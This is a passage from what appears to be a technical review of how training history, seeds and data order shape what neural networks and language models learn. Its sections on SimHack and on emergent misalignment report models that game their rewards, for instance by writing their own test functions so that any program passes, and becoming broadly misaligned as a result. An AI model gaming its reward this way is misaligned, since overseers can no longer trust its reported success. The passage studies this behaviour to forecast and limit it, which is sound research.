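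The experiment also used only one seed per agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the seed could matter. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze in which Langosco and colleagues had tested color against shape. They trained the first 100 to reach a yellow line, varying only the seed. When these agents then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many preferred the line, but others preferred the gem. In another experiment, only one of 512 agents was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

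A difference between two of Brown and Young's agents that trained in opposite orders could therefore be due to chance. Averages over many agents are more reliable, but the agents were not all independent. All eight copies of an agent inherited any quirk of its first stage, so the 96 two-stage agents came from only 12 separate first-stage runs.

The ranking of features is uncertain because it comes from one network design. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than color, while most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first 100 agents preferred a yellow gem, which matched their training goal in color but not shape, to a red line. Both studies used PPO and convolutional networks in mazes, so even modest changes to the images or the network may reverse the ranking. The fitted saliency matrix therefore may not apply to other agents, although the projection formula may still work with a different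 matrix.

The mazes also suit a model that adds up the values of separate features, because every goal is a combination of one color and one shape. But even in the mazes, requiring an object's value to be the sum of its feature values raises the lowest possible loss to 0.125, from 0.092 when each object can have its own value. Goals such as honesty or gaining power may not divide into features that anyone can list in advance, and without such a list, researchers cannot calculate which early goals would block which later ones.

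## How an agent's own behavior reinforces its first successes

Brown and Young decided which object their agents trained on at each stage. Within a stage, an agent partly determines its own training data, because it learns only from the actions it takes. If it happens to reach the coin by running right, it will run right more often and get more practice at it. A network trained on a fixed dataset has no such feedback, because its mistakes do not change which examples come next.

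*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) calculates how quickly an agent learns when its data come from its own actions. Let u be the probability that the agent takes the correct action. In supervised learning, where the data specify the correct action, the gradient is proportional to 1 − u. In reinforcement learning, it is proportional to u(1 − u), because the agent has to take the action before it can earn the reward. At u = 0.01, the gradient is 100 times smaller in reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, an agent learned two tasks that shared a weight, and progress on whichever task was ahead could stop or reverse progress on the other. This interference disappeared when the agent acted uniformly at random during training.

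An agent also benefits from choosing its own data. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari games. One agent played, and the other learned from the same data in the same order but started with different weights. The passive agent usually did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. An agent that plays can correct an overestimate by trying the action, which a passive learner can't do. But it will avoid actions it underestimates, so only exploration can correct those errors.

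### Two actions with equal rewards

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions that both earn reward r. It has a score for each action, θ₁ and θ₂, and takes action 1 with probability p = e^θ₁/(e^θ₁ + e^θ₂). The log-odds of action 1 are z = ln[p/(1 − p)] = θ₁ − θ₂. Plain policy gradient, with step size η and one action per update, changes the scores in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely:

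- With probability p, the agent takes action 1. θ₁ rises by ηr(1 − p) and θ₂ falls by the same amount, so z rises by 2ηr(1 − p).
- With probability 1 − p, it takes action 2, and z falls by 2ηrp.

The expected change in z is

p · 2ηr(1 − p) − (1 − p) · 2ηrp = 0,

and its variance is

p[2ηr(1 − p)]² + (1 − p)[2ηrp]² = 4η²r²p(1 − p).

The reward favors neither action, but the policy still moves because of which actions the agent happens to sample. Genetic drift changes the frequencies of two equally fit variants in the same way. With ηr = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the standard deviation of one step is 0.1, so after 100 steps z has typically moved by a little less than 1, enough to take p from 50% to about 70%.

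The movement slows as the policy nears certainty. At p = 0.99, the standard deviation of a step is only 0.02. In 99% of updates, the agent takes action 1 and z rises by 0.002. In the other 1%, it takes action 2 and z falls by 0.198. Unlike drift in a finite population, which eventually eliminates one of the variants, this policy would always swing back if training never ended. But it spends most of its time close to certainty, so a finite training run will often end there.

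Most methods subtract a baseline b, usually an estimate of the average reward, so r becomes r − b in these formulas. If both rewards are equal and the baseline is exact, every update is zero and the drift disappears. A baseline 10% too low still leaves 1% of the variance.

### How a small lead grows

In practice, an agent also tries actions that fail. Suppose actions 1 and 2 earn r and have probabilities p₁ and p₂, while a third action has probability q and earns nothing. The average reward is r(1 − q), so each success is better than average by rq. The expected change in θ₁ is ηp₁rq, and in θ₂ it is ηp₂rq. The log of the ratio p₁/p₂ therefore changes on average by

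ηrq(p₁ − p₂).

When two successful actions earn the same reward, training widens the gap in favor of the one the agent already takes more often. Subtracting a baseline doesn't prevent this, because both actions still earn more than average. The effect weakens as failures become rare, so much of the choice between two equally good behaviors may happen while the agent is still learning to do the task.

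Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, tested this in a simple simulation with 20 possible answers, three of them correct. They ran GRPO with five seeds from each starting point. When the three correct answers began equally likely, one came to dominate in every run, but which one depended on chance. The first answer won three times and the others once each. When their initial shares were 41%, 32% and 27%, the early leader won all five times, so the outcome depended mostly on history. With only five runs, however, this result is still compatible with the leader losing up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence.

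*Echo Chamber* (2025) reports a similar narrowing in small language models, where reinforcement learning amplified one style of solving math problems from pretraining and suppressed the others. The amplified style was usually the most accurate. But doubling the amount of a less accurate style in pretraining led reinforcement learning to amplify that style instead, even though the mix of styles the model produced beforehand was about the same. Pretraining can therefore influence which behavior reinforcement learning amplifies without noticeably changing how often the model uses that behavior beforehand.

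Training may strengthen habits from pretraining even if the reward carries no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on a math test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. One explanation, described in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is clipping, which limits how much an update can change a probability in relative terms. With a limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60% but only from 1% to 1.2%, so clipping could favor what the model already tends to do. Other researchers think this effect is too small to matter, or that the Qwen model had seen the test problems in pretraining.

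Besides amplifying complete behaviors, reinforcement learning can also combine simple steps into new strategies, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found. This happened reliably only if pretraining had put enough emphasis on those steps, so training history still limited what the model could discover.

### When practice raises the reward

So far, the two successful actions have always earned the same reward. But an agent usually gets better at what it practices. Suppose that action 1 earns r + cp and action 2 earns r + c(1 − p), where c is the benefit of practice. This assumes that skill depends only on how often the agent currently takes each action. The expected change in the log-odds is then

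2ηp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂) = 2ηcp(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it, so any lead tends to grow. Subtracting the average reward doesn't change this, because the rewards are no longer equal.

At first, chance still matters more than the lead. With η = 0.1, r = 0.5, c = 1 and p = 0.6, the change per step has an expected value of about 0.01 and, without a baseline, a standard deviation of about 0.1. Over many steps, the total expected change grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows in proportion to the square root of that number, so the two are equal after roughly 100 steps.

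An early lead can also keep an agent on the worse action. Suppose action 2 benefits more from practice and earns 0.5 + 1.5(1 − p), while action 1 still earns 0.5 + p. Fully practiced, action 2 would earn 2 and action 1 only 1.5. But action 1 earns more whenever p is above 0.6, so an agent that has passed that point will tend to keep practicing action 1. It would have to accept a lower reward for a while to become good at action 2, much as a population would have to cross a fitness valley to reach a higher peak.

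In some real training methods, an action's reward rises with its frequency. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) analyzes one that doesn't use correct answers. The model answers each problem several times and is rewarded for answers that match its own majority answer. With two possible answers and three attempts, the expected push toward an answer with probability p is again proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The model therefore becomes more certain of the answer it already favored, whether or not that answer is correct.

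Ding also shows how a habit can spread from one problem to others. Training on each problem changes weights that affect all of them, so a slight shared bias towards one answer can grow while the model is still undecided (p between about 21% and 79%). Using more problems slows learning on each one, which gives the bias more time to grow. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem. In an earlier study that Ding cites, training was stable with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model consistently learned to exploit the reward.

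### Forecasting when reward hacking takes over

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. A model can't learn an exploit it never tries, but once it stumbles on one, training makes the model more likely to use that exploit again. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied when reward hacking takes over, using 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with two Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. The runs covered 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, problem order and settings such as the learning rate.

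In most of the runs, the model could write its own test function and earn full reward for any program that passed it. Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. Runs with identical recipes reached this point at different times, so the researchers forecast a distribution of onset times. The initial rate of hacking did not reliably predict the onset. Some models that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach it, while a model that seldom hacked at first could discover the exploit and quickly come to use it more often.

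Their simulator, SimHack, tracks behavior instead of weights:

1. For each problem, estimate how likely the model's attempt is to be correct, a hack or neither before reinforcement learning begins.
2. Draw random attempts from these probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities using a rule fitted to real reference runs. The rule amplifies or suppresses existing tendencies and also lets what happens on one problem affect behavior on others.
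4. Repeat until the end of training, then run the whole simulation again, 100 times in total.

Deng and colleagues fitted the rule to ten runs of the smaller model and tested it on eight recipes for the larger one, running each recipe ten times. The table compares the rule's forecasts with the simplest alternative, running the recipe five times and using the results to predict five other runs.

| Forecast based on | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
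|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The second row shows the effect of chance, with median onsets differing by almost a quarter on average between two sets of five runs that used the same recipe. For one of the eight recipes, both methods had zero error, probably because no run reached the onset before training ended. Without this recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. All the recipes used the same pool of problems as the reference runs, so the test does not show that SimHack can forecast hacking on new tasks.

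The order of the problems also had a large effect. Four orders that the researchers designed by hand and selected using SimHack delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four more ordinary orders. Starting with the easiest problems made hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because it leaves the hard problems for the end, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks.

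Random variation between training runs can also hide the effect of the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives with three seeds each. Across the three seeds for one objective, one behavioral measure was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, a wider spread than the difference between the two objectives. Seeds affect results in supervised training too, but in reinforcement learning they also change which data the agent learns from.

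The point in training at which a model starts to hack rewards may affect more than how it writes code. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Language models that learned to hack rewards in the company's own training environments became emergently misaligned, much like the models fine-tuned on insecure code. If that is right, a chance discovery during training could affect a model's general character.

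Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, studied the effect outside a company's production environments. In one experiment, they tried inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the hack so that the model doesn't learn it as general misbehavior. Someone replying in the comments under their post agreed that it is hard to conclude much from that experiment, because the rates of misalignment were low and the error bars fairly wide.

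### When early experience damages later learning

An agent may fail to change its behavior even after it has gathered the experience it needs. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They let the agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on these alone and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new data points, it still had not recovered. The primacy bias is their name for this tendency to overfit early experience, which harms later learning.

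No one would train an agent like that in practice, but an agent trained in a milder version of this setup, with nine updates per step, also performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The data had been good enough, so the problem was in the first agent's network. Unlike the passive learners that failed in Atari games, the new agent also went on to act for itself, so it could correct its mistakes.

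The remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience. Each score in the table is the average of the middle half of the results across tasks. The three methods are standard algorithms, and the Atari and robot control scores use different scales.

| Method and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
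| SAC, robot control | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robot control from images | 569 | 762 |

Later work links the primacy bias to loss of plasticity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists less varied internal features as a cause of this loss, in addition to inactive neurons and growing weights. The bias also appears in pretraining. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that extensive early training on one kind of data could make models with 100 million to 1 billion weights worse at learning another kind later. Smaller models were more vulnerable, possibly because larger ones can use different neurons for the new data.

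These experiments measured performance rather than goals, so they would not reveal a primacy bias in an agent that had learned the wrong goal but still earned full reward.

### What exploration, entropy bonuses and resets can do

Exploration can keep an agent from settling on a worse action before it has tried the better one often enough. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between an action that earns 1 and one that earns nothing. They used natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so learning does not slow down near certainty. They also set the baseline to −1, so even the action that earned nothing was reinforced when the agent took it. As the step size increased, the number of runs that got stuck on that action rose from 5 to 14 to 22 out of 100.

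Chung and colleagues proved that enough exploration prevents this. The policy converges on the best action if a separate rule chooses the actions, the updates correct for the difference between that rule and the policy, and the smallest probability the rule gives any action falls more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps. The proof assumes a single best action, so it doesn't guarantee which of two equally rewarded goals an agent will learn.

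More exploration can make the outcome depend less on luck without improving it. If a model hacks in one attempt out of 1,000, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a hack, and a batch of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Deng and colleagues found that more attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier. With enough exploration, every run might discover the exploit.

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. In the example with practice, a bonus of strength τ times the policy's entropy changes the expected movement of the log-odds to

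2ηp(1 − p)[c(2p − 1) − τz].

Near p = 0.5, 2p − 1 is about z/2, so a small lead grows if τ is less than c/2 and shrinks if τ is greater. A bonus below c/2 only limits how large the lead gets. With c = 1 and τ = 0.25, half that threshold, the agent ends up choosing one action about 98% of the time. It still occasionally tries the other action, which would help if the rewards later changed.

A strong bonus also encourages actions that fail. In the simulation by Lochab and colleagues, increasing the bonus kept the three correct answers in use but made wrong answers more common. They instead added a penalty for uneven use of the correct answers, which preserved variety with almost no increase in errors. Such a penalty requires knowing which answers count as different. A model may vary its wording a great deal and still use the same strategy, or perhaps pursue the same goal, every time.

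Variety in a model's behavior can also reduce the influence of history on the next stage of training. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) show in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that many policy-gradient methods reduce this variety as a side effect, leaving the model less able to explore. Models trained with their methods for controlling entropy, a measure of this variety, performed better and remained easier to train on new tasks.

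Resetting an agent's weights leaves its stored data in place. Nikishin and colleagues found that agents recovered quickly after a reset because they kept their past experience, and that deleting it at each reset badly hurt performance. If an agent had spent most of its time running right, a reset network would learn mainly from examples of running right and might well acquire the same goal again. Removing the habit would also require new experience in which running right and reaching the coin lead to different rewards.

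## Traces that training order leaves in later behavior

In reinforcement learning, an agent partly determines its own data, but developers decide the order of the training stages. They choose which texts a language model is trained on early and late in pretraining, and what kinds of fine-tuning follow. Two models trained on the same data in different orders usually end up with different weights. A short calculation shows why, and experiments have begun to show when this difference affects later behavior.

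### One step on A, then one on B

Suppose a network with weights θ₀ takes one gradient descent step on dataset A and one on dataset B, both with step size η. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two losses at θ₀, and let H_A and H_B be the matrices of the losses' second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move.

1. The step on A moves the weights to θ₀ − ηg_A.
2. At this new point, the gradient for B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A.
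3. The step on B subtracts η times this new gradient, so the network ends at θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A.
4. By the same reasoning, the opposite order ends at θ_BA ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_A g_B.

Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B),

with an error proportional to η³. Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses a Lie bracket. It appears because training calculates the second step from wherever the first one left the weights. Mutations are different in this respect. A genotype with mutations A and B is the same whichever came first, so order matters in evolution only if it affects which mutations spread.

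For example, suppose a network has a single weight θ. The loss on A is ½θ², which pulls the weight towards 0, and the loss on B is ½(θ − 1)², which pulls it towards 1. If the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate η is 0.1, one step on A and then one on B takes it from 0 to 0 to 0.1, while the reverse order takes it from 0 to 0.1 to 0.09. The results differ by 0.01, or η², and the weight ends slightly closer to the target of whichever dataset came last. If both losses pulled towards the same value, the order would make no difference.

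To find out how order affects some behavior, let L_E be a loss that measures it and g_E the gradient of that loss. Then

L_E(θ_AB) − L_E(θ_BA) ≈ η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

If this quantity is negative, training on A first gives the lower loss. *Commute Your Domains* (Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya, 2025) uses the same bracket to identify when changing the order of two kinds of data would help, and tests the method by pretraining a bilingual language model.

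### How well the formula predicts real order effects

In *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, Sweeney (2026) measured how often the formula picks the better of two orders of the same batches. Guessing would be right half the time. Training used plain SGD and, in most of the language-model tests, updated only 1–2% of the weights. The first two results columns are for Qwen2.5-1.5B and the last is for Llama-3.2-1B.

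| Steps on each dataset | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Predicting ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| 5 | – | – | 94.3% |
| 10 | – | – | 89.4% |
| 20 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| 50 | – | – | 65.3% |

The formula uses only gradients and curvature near the starting point, so it becomes less reliable as the weights move away from that point. Even 50 steps is far fewer than in a real stage of training, which often takes thousands.

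It also works poorly with AdamW, the usual training method for language models. In the ordinary-text test, accuracy after 20 steps was 57.1% with AdamW and 81.5% with SGD. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, and according to *Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, 2026), this can make the effect of order proportional to η instead of η².

Simple momentum, which adds a fraction μ of the previous movement to each step, makes the order of two steps matter even if neither loss has any curvature. In that case, A then B moves the weights by −η[(1 + μ)g_A + g_B], and B then A moves them by −η[g_A + (1 + μ)g_B]. The difference is ημ(g_B − g_A). With plain momentum, this part of the order effect is temporary, because later steps would keep applying the second gradient until its total contribution matched that of the first.

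Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured the size of the order effect as well as its direction. They divided the distance between the two endpoints by the total distance moved, which for small steps should equal ηκ, where

κ = ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / ‖g_A + g_B‖.

In seven language models with up to 7 billion weights, 94% of the measurements in the middle of the range were within 10% of this prediction. The step size at which order accounted for a tenth of the movement ranged from about 0.00002 to 0.05, depending on the model and the tasks. Within one model, κ differed by a factor of up to 15 between pairs of tasks, so some pairs are far more sensitive to order than others. Similarly, order mattered in Brown and Young's mazes mainly when two goals shared a feature.

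The agreement depended on using the same examples for the prediction and the training steps. In a stricter test, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko calculated the bracket from one sample of each task and took the training steps on another. The predicted and actual differences pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.043, compared with 0.9987 with the same examples. The test was formally invalid because the planned step size fell outside the permitted range for 73 of the 120 combinations of model, seed and task pair. However, the remaining 47 also failed.

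If the effect of swapping A and B depends mostly on which examples represent them, it reflects chance more than training history. But Sweeney found more consistency in the models' outputs. Brackets calculated from separate batches shared 93–97% of the 20 tokens they affected most, compared with 35–49% for random directions. A direction in weight space may change a lot between batches while its largest effects on the output stay similar.

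Those effects were concentrated on a small number of tokens. When the two datasets were code and legal text, for example, nine of the 20 most affected tokens were digits. Training Qwen-3-4B with 90% less weight on ten of the most affected tokens reduced the difference in loss between the two training orders by a median of 32%. Reducing the weight on other, equally common tokens by the same amount had almost no effect.

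### Does further training erase the trace?

Sweeney also tried to work out the order of training from the finished models. The formula matched each model to its order in 66 of 72 cases when given both models, their common starting point and the two datasets. When given only one of the two models, it did no better than guessing for three of the four language models tested.

The trace faded quickly. In 20 runs with Qwen-3-4B, both models of a pair took the same further training steps on a third dataset. The median share of the original difference remaining along the predicted direction was 27% after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after 16. The difference could have turned in other directions, so the models weren't necessarily becoming identical. In the forking experiments described earlier, tiny early differences between copies of an image classifier grew until the copies were in separate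 basins.

Order effects can also take a long time to appear. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares models pretrained on texts in random order with models pretrained on texts sorted by linguistic measures. After 10 to 60 billion tokens, the orders gave similar results. As training continued towards 300 billion tokens, the loss of small models trained in random order fell and then rose. Reversing one of the sorted orders lowered accuracy for most of training. But reversing an order also changes which texts come last, and these may matter more than the texts that come first.

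### Models that matched until the next stage

The term H_B g_A describes how a step on A changes the model's response to B. So earlier training might affect how a model responds to later training even if it has no visible effect on the model's current behavior. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested this possibility. They began with a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, a language model with 1 billion weights, that had trained on about 49 billion tokens. From it they made six branches, each of which continued pretraining on 500 million tokens of one kind of text:

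- ordinary web text
- web text chosen with a different filter
- prose about how AI models should behave
- safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of them
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

All six models then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After that, they went through DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers, which trained them to be helpful but did not target safety.

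After instruction tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. The two also scored within about a point of each other on general ability and instruction following. DPO then lowered both refusal rates, but by different amounts. The table shows the drop in refusal rate, in percentage points, on three sets of harmful requests, excluding prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

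| Test | Web branch | Safety branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety branch therefore went from refusing slightly less than the web branch to refusing about 7 points more. XSTest accounts for two thirds of the average difference.

How well the extra text protected refusal depended on its content. Mathematical text and the differently filtered web text gave no protection, and prose about AI behavior gave no consistent protection. That prose contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did, so exposure to refusals alone probably doesn't explain the effect. However, the educational text gave partial protection, and after DPO that branch's refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety branch's. The protective effect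 may therefore not be specific to safety.

To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. Refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the branch that got the safety text last and by 35.9 points in the branch that got it first. Putting the safety text first gave about as little protection as leaving it out. So 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the safety text's effect, although that effect survived instruction tuning when the safety text came last.

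Reinforcement learning produced a similar difference. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train the web and safety branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and only 6.1 in the safety branch. On a second arithmetic task, refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. Neither reward was related to refusal. This resembles the antibiotic experiment, in which history had the largest effect on resistance to a drug the bacteria no longer encountered.

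The effect weakened when the extra text made up a smaller share of all the text the model had been trained on. The researchers added the same 500 million tokens at later checkpoints, and the table shows how much less refusal fell in the safety branch than in the web branch. These figures include the overlapping test prompts, so the first is slightly higher than the 8.2 points above.

| Tokens before the final window | Size of the window relative to them | Protection |
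|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The middle figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true value may be zero. At 4 trillion tokens, the models refused almost every AdvBench request even after DPO, which left little room for a difference on that test. But shrinking the extra text at the 49-billion-token checkpoint also shrank the difference, which was still clear with 50 million tokens and almost gone with 5 million. If the effect depends on the amount of safety text relative to earlier training text, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text for the same protection.

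The study's three seeds varied only the stages after pretraining. Each branch in the main comparison came from a single run on its 500 million tokens, so a quirk of that run could have contributed to the result. Other runs make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. A new branch trained on the safety text only once, instead of 2.3 times, kept most of the protection. In Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, the web branch lost 25.3 points and the safety branch 10.5, although these two branches started less evenly matched than those in the main comparison.

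It is less clear whether the safety text changed anything like a goal. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and the two branches' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness when a separate classifier scored them. Lu and colleagues also compared the models' values and their sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and found no differences that held up when they changed the scoring method. The experiment shows that models can display a habit equally often and still differ in how well it survives further training. Xie and colleagues found something similar in proteins that bound the same partners but responded differently to the next round of selection.

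### Opposite orders with the same ending

Lu's branches differed in what they were trained on last. In the digit experiment described earlier, Mutlu avoided this by training both networks in a pair on two groups of digits in opposite orders, then giving them the same long final stage. After 50,000 updates in that stage, the networks' average accuracies were 98.5% and 98.3%. Their internal activations differed by 0.190, up from 0.153 after 10,000 updates, though with only five pairs the increase could be due to chance.

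The difference in activations also appeared without splitting the digits into two groups. In another version, both tasks contained all ten digits, but one task's images were rotated by 90°. The difference was 0.162 when the pairs reached matching accuracy.

The type of neuron may also matter. Standard neurons output zero for any negative input, so they stop learning from examples that put them in that range. When Mutlu replaced them with neurons that keep a small slope for negative inputs, the difference after 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115. It fell in all five pairs, but the change was not significant in a conventional test (p = 0.097).

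Mutlu reports no baseline pairs of networks that learned the tasks in the same order with different seeds. The best comparison would start both networks from the same initial weights, train both on 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and vary only how the examples were shuffled. If these pairs also differed by about 0.19, reversing the tasks would have had no effect beyond chance. This is realistic because image classifiers can be very sensitive to tiny changes early in training. Without the baseline, the result shows that early differences can last, but not that task order caused them.

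One smaller result does point to an effect of the order itself. New classifiers trained on the frozen activations with 50 examples per digit did better if the network had learned 0 to 4 first. Averaged over several repetitions, the advantage was 0.5 percentage points and appeared in 15 of 20 pairs, whereas chance should not consistently favor either order. The advantage nearly vanished with 500 examples per digit.

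### Changing a setting and changing it back

Training history includes settings as well as data. A system shows hysteresis if changing a setting and then changing it back leaves the system in a different state. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for hysteresis in the language model Mistral-7B during DPO. The setting was β, which balances fitting the preferred answers against staying close to the starting model. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, although in the usual derivation of DPO a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

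One group of runs used β = 0.01 for 200 steps. The other used β = 0.02 for 200 steps, then β = 0.01 for 200 more. The scores below, each averaged over five seeds, compare the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers. A positive score means the model favors the correct answer.

| Test | 0.01 throughout | 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Following a format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
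| Resisting false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Both groups ended with the same β, but the second did worse on all three tests. Pollanen concludes that training at a higher β can cause lasting damage. However, the second group also trained for twice as many steps, and no group trained for 400 steps at 0.01, so the extra training alone could have caused the decline. A better test would compare two paths of equal length, one approaching 0.01 from above and the other from below.

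The tests were also very small, with three logic questions, four on format and two on false claims. At some settings near this value of β, the logic score was positive with one seed and negative with another.

### Schedules that made little difference

Some changes to the path of training have little effect on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, where the choice of training data had already mattered more than the random seed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps, using different learning rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it partway through, and others cycled it up and down. If the loss landscape contained an accessible solution that fit the financial advice without making the model broadly misaligned, one of these schedules might have found it.

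The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest gap in alignment scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap was 16 to 17 points with 24 questions. It fell to about 4 points with 200 general questions and about 2 with 320 questions about harm, which suggests that most of the original gap was noise. On the largest set, alignment correlated with training loss at 0.84, so runs that had learned the risky advice better tended to behave worse in general, largely regardless of the schedule.

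This is evidence against one kind of path dependence, but all the runs started from the same model and used the same data. The comparison was therefore between different routes through one stage of training, while Lu and colleagues changed what the model had learned before that stage. The training data also differed in how directly they affected the behavior being tested. Training on consistently harmful financial advice rewards harmful answers, whereas the preference pairs and arithmetic problems in Lu's study did not directly reward either refusing or complying. An earlier difference is more likely to survive when later training neither rewards nor penalizes it.

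Zhang and colleagues also found signs that the model's earlier training influenced which questions it answered badly. Across the 320 questions about harm, the fine-tuned models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the original pretrained model, even though the model had gone through instruction tuning in between. The model's activations on the questions alone, before fine-tuning, predicted 20–50% of the variation in later alignment scores. But some questions may lead almost any model to give harmful answers. Comparing the scores with those of a pretrained model from another family would help show how much of the pattern comes from this model's own history.

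## Predicting and steering the final goal

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two ways to predict which of several reward-fitting behaviors a model will end up with. The first is to rank the finished solutions by a fixed preference, such as simplicity. If the preference is for the circuit with the fewest parts, anyone can compare two finished circuits by inspection. The second is to follow the order in which the network learns things. This requires a rule for which circuits form in the first 10% of training, then a rule for what forms next given those circuits, and so on to the end. Brown and Young's model of maze agents uses the second method, because it simulates each stage from the result of the one before.

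### How much weight space each solution fills

One possible fixed bias in training is toward solutions that fill a larger share of weight space. If we drew a network's weights at random many times and kept only the networks that fit the training data, some solutions would turn up far more often than others, because many more settings of the weights produce them. If gradient descent found solutions with the same frequencies, we could predict the outcome of training without following its path.

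Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this idea. They treated a function f as one complete set of answers to a fixed list of test examples. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights produce f. For a function that fits the training data S, the probability of finding it by random sampling is

P_B(f | S) = P(f)/P(S),

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. The researchers compared this with P_SGD(f | S), the probability that gradient descent from random initial weights ends at f.

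In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The researchers trained it on 10,000 images until it got them all right, then recorded its answers on 100 others. They did this a million times with different initial weights. Random weights almost never fit 10,000 images, so the researchers compared the trained networks with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that approximates very wide random networks.

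There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label 100 images as even or odd. Yet the same few tens of labelings made up 90% of the results from both gradient descent and random sampling. The two methods' probabilities for a given labeling usually agreed within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other kinds of network, other data and several variants of gradient descent. They conclude that a network's bias towards functions that generalize well exists mostly before training begins.

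The agreement is impressive across 30 orders of magnitude, but a factor of ten matters when only two goals are possible, because it is the difference between even odds and 10 to 1. Training details also had some effect. With one training method, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

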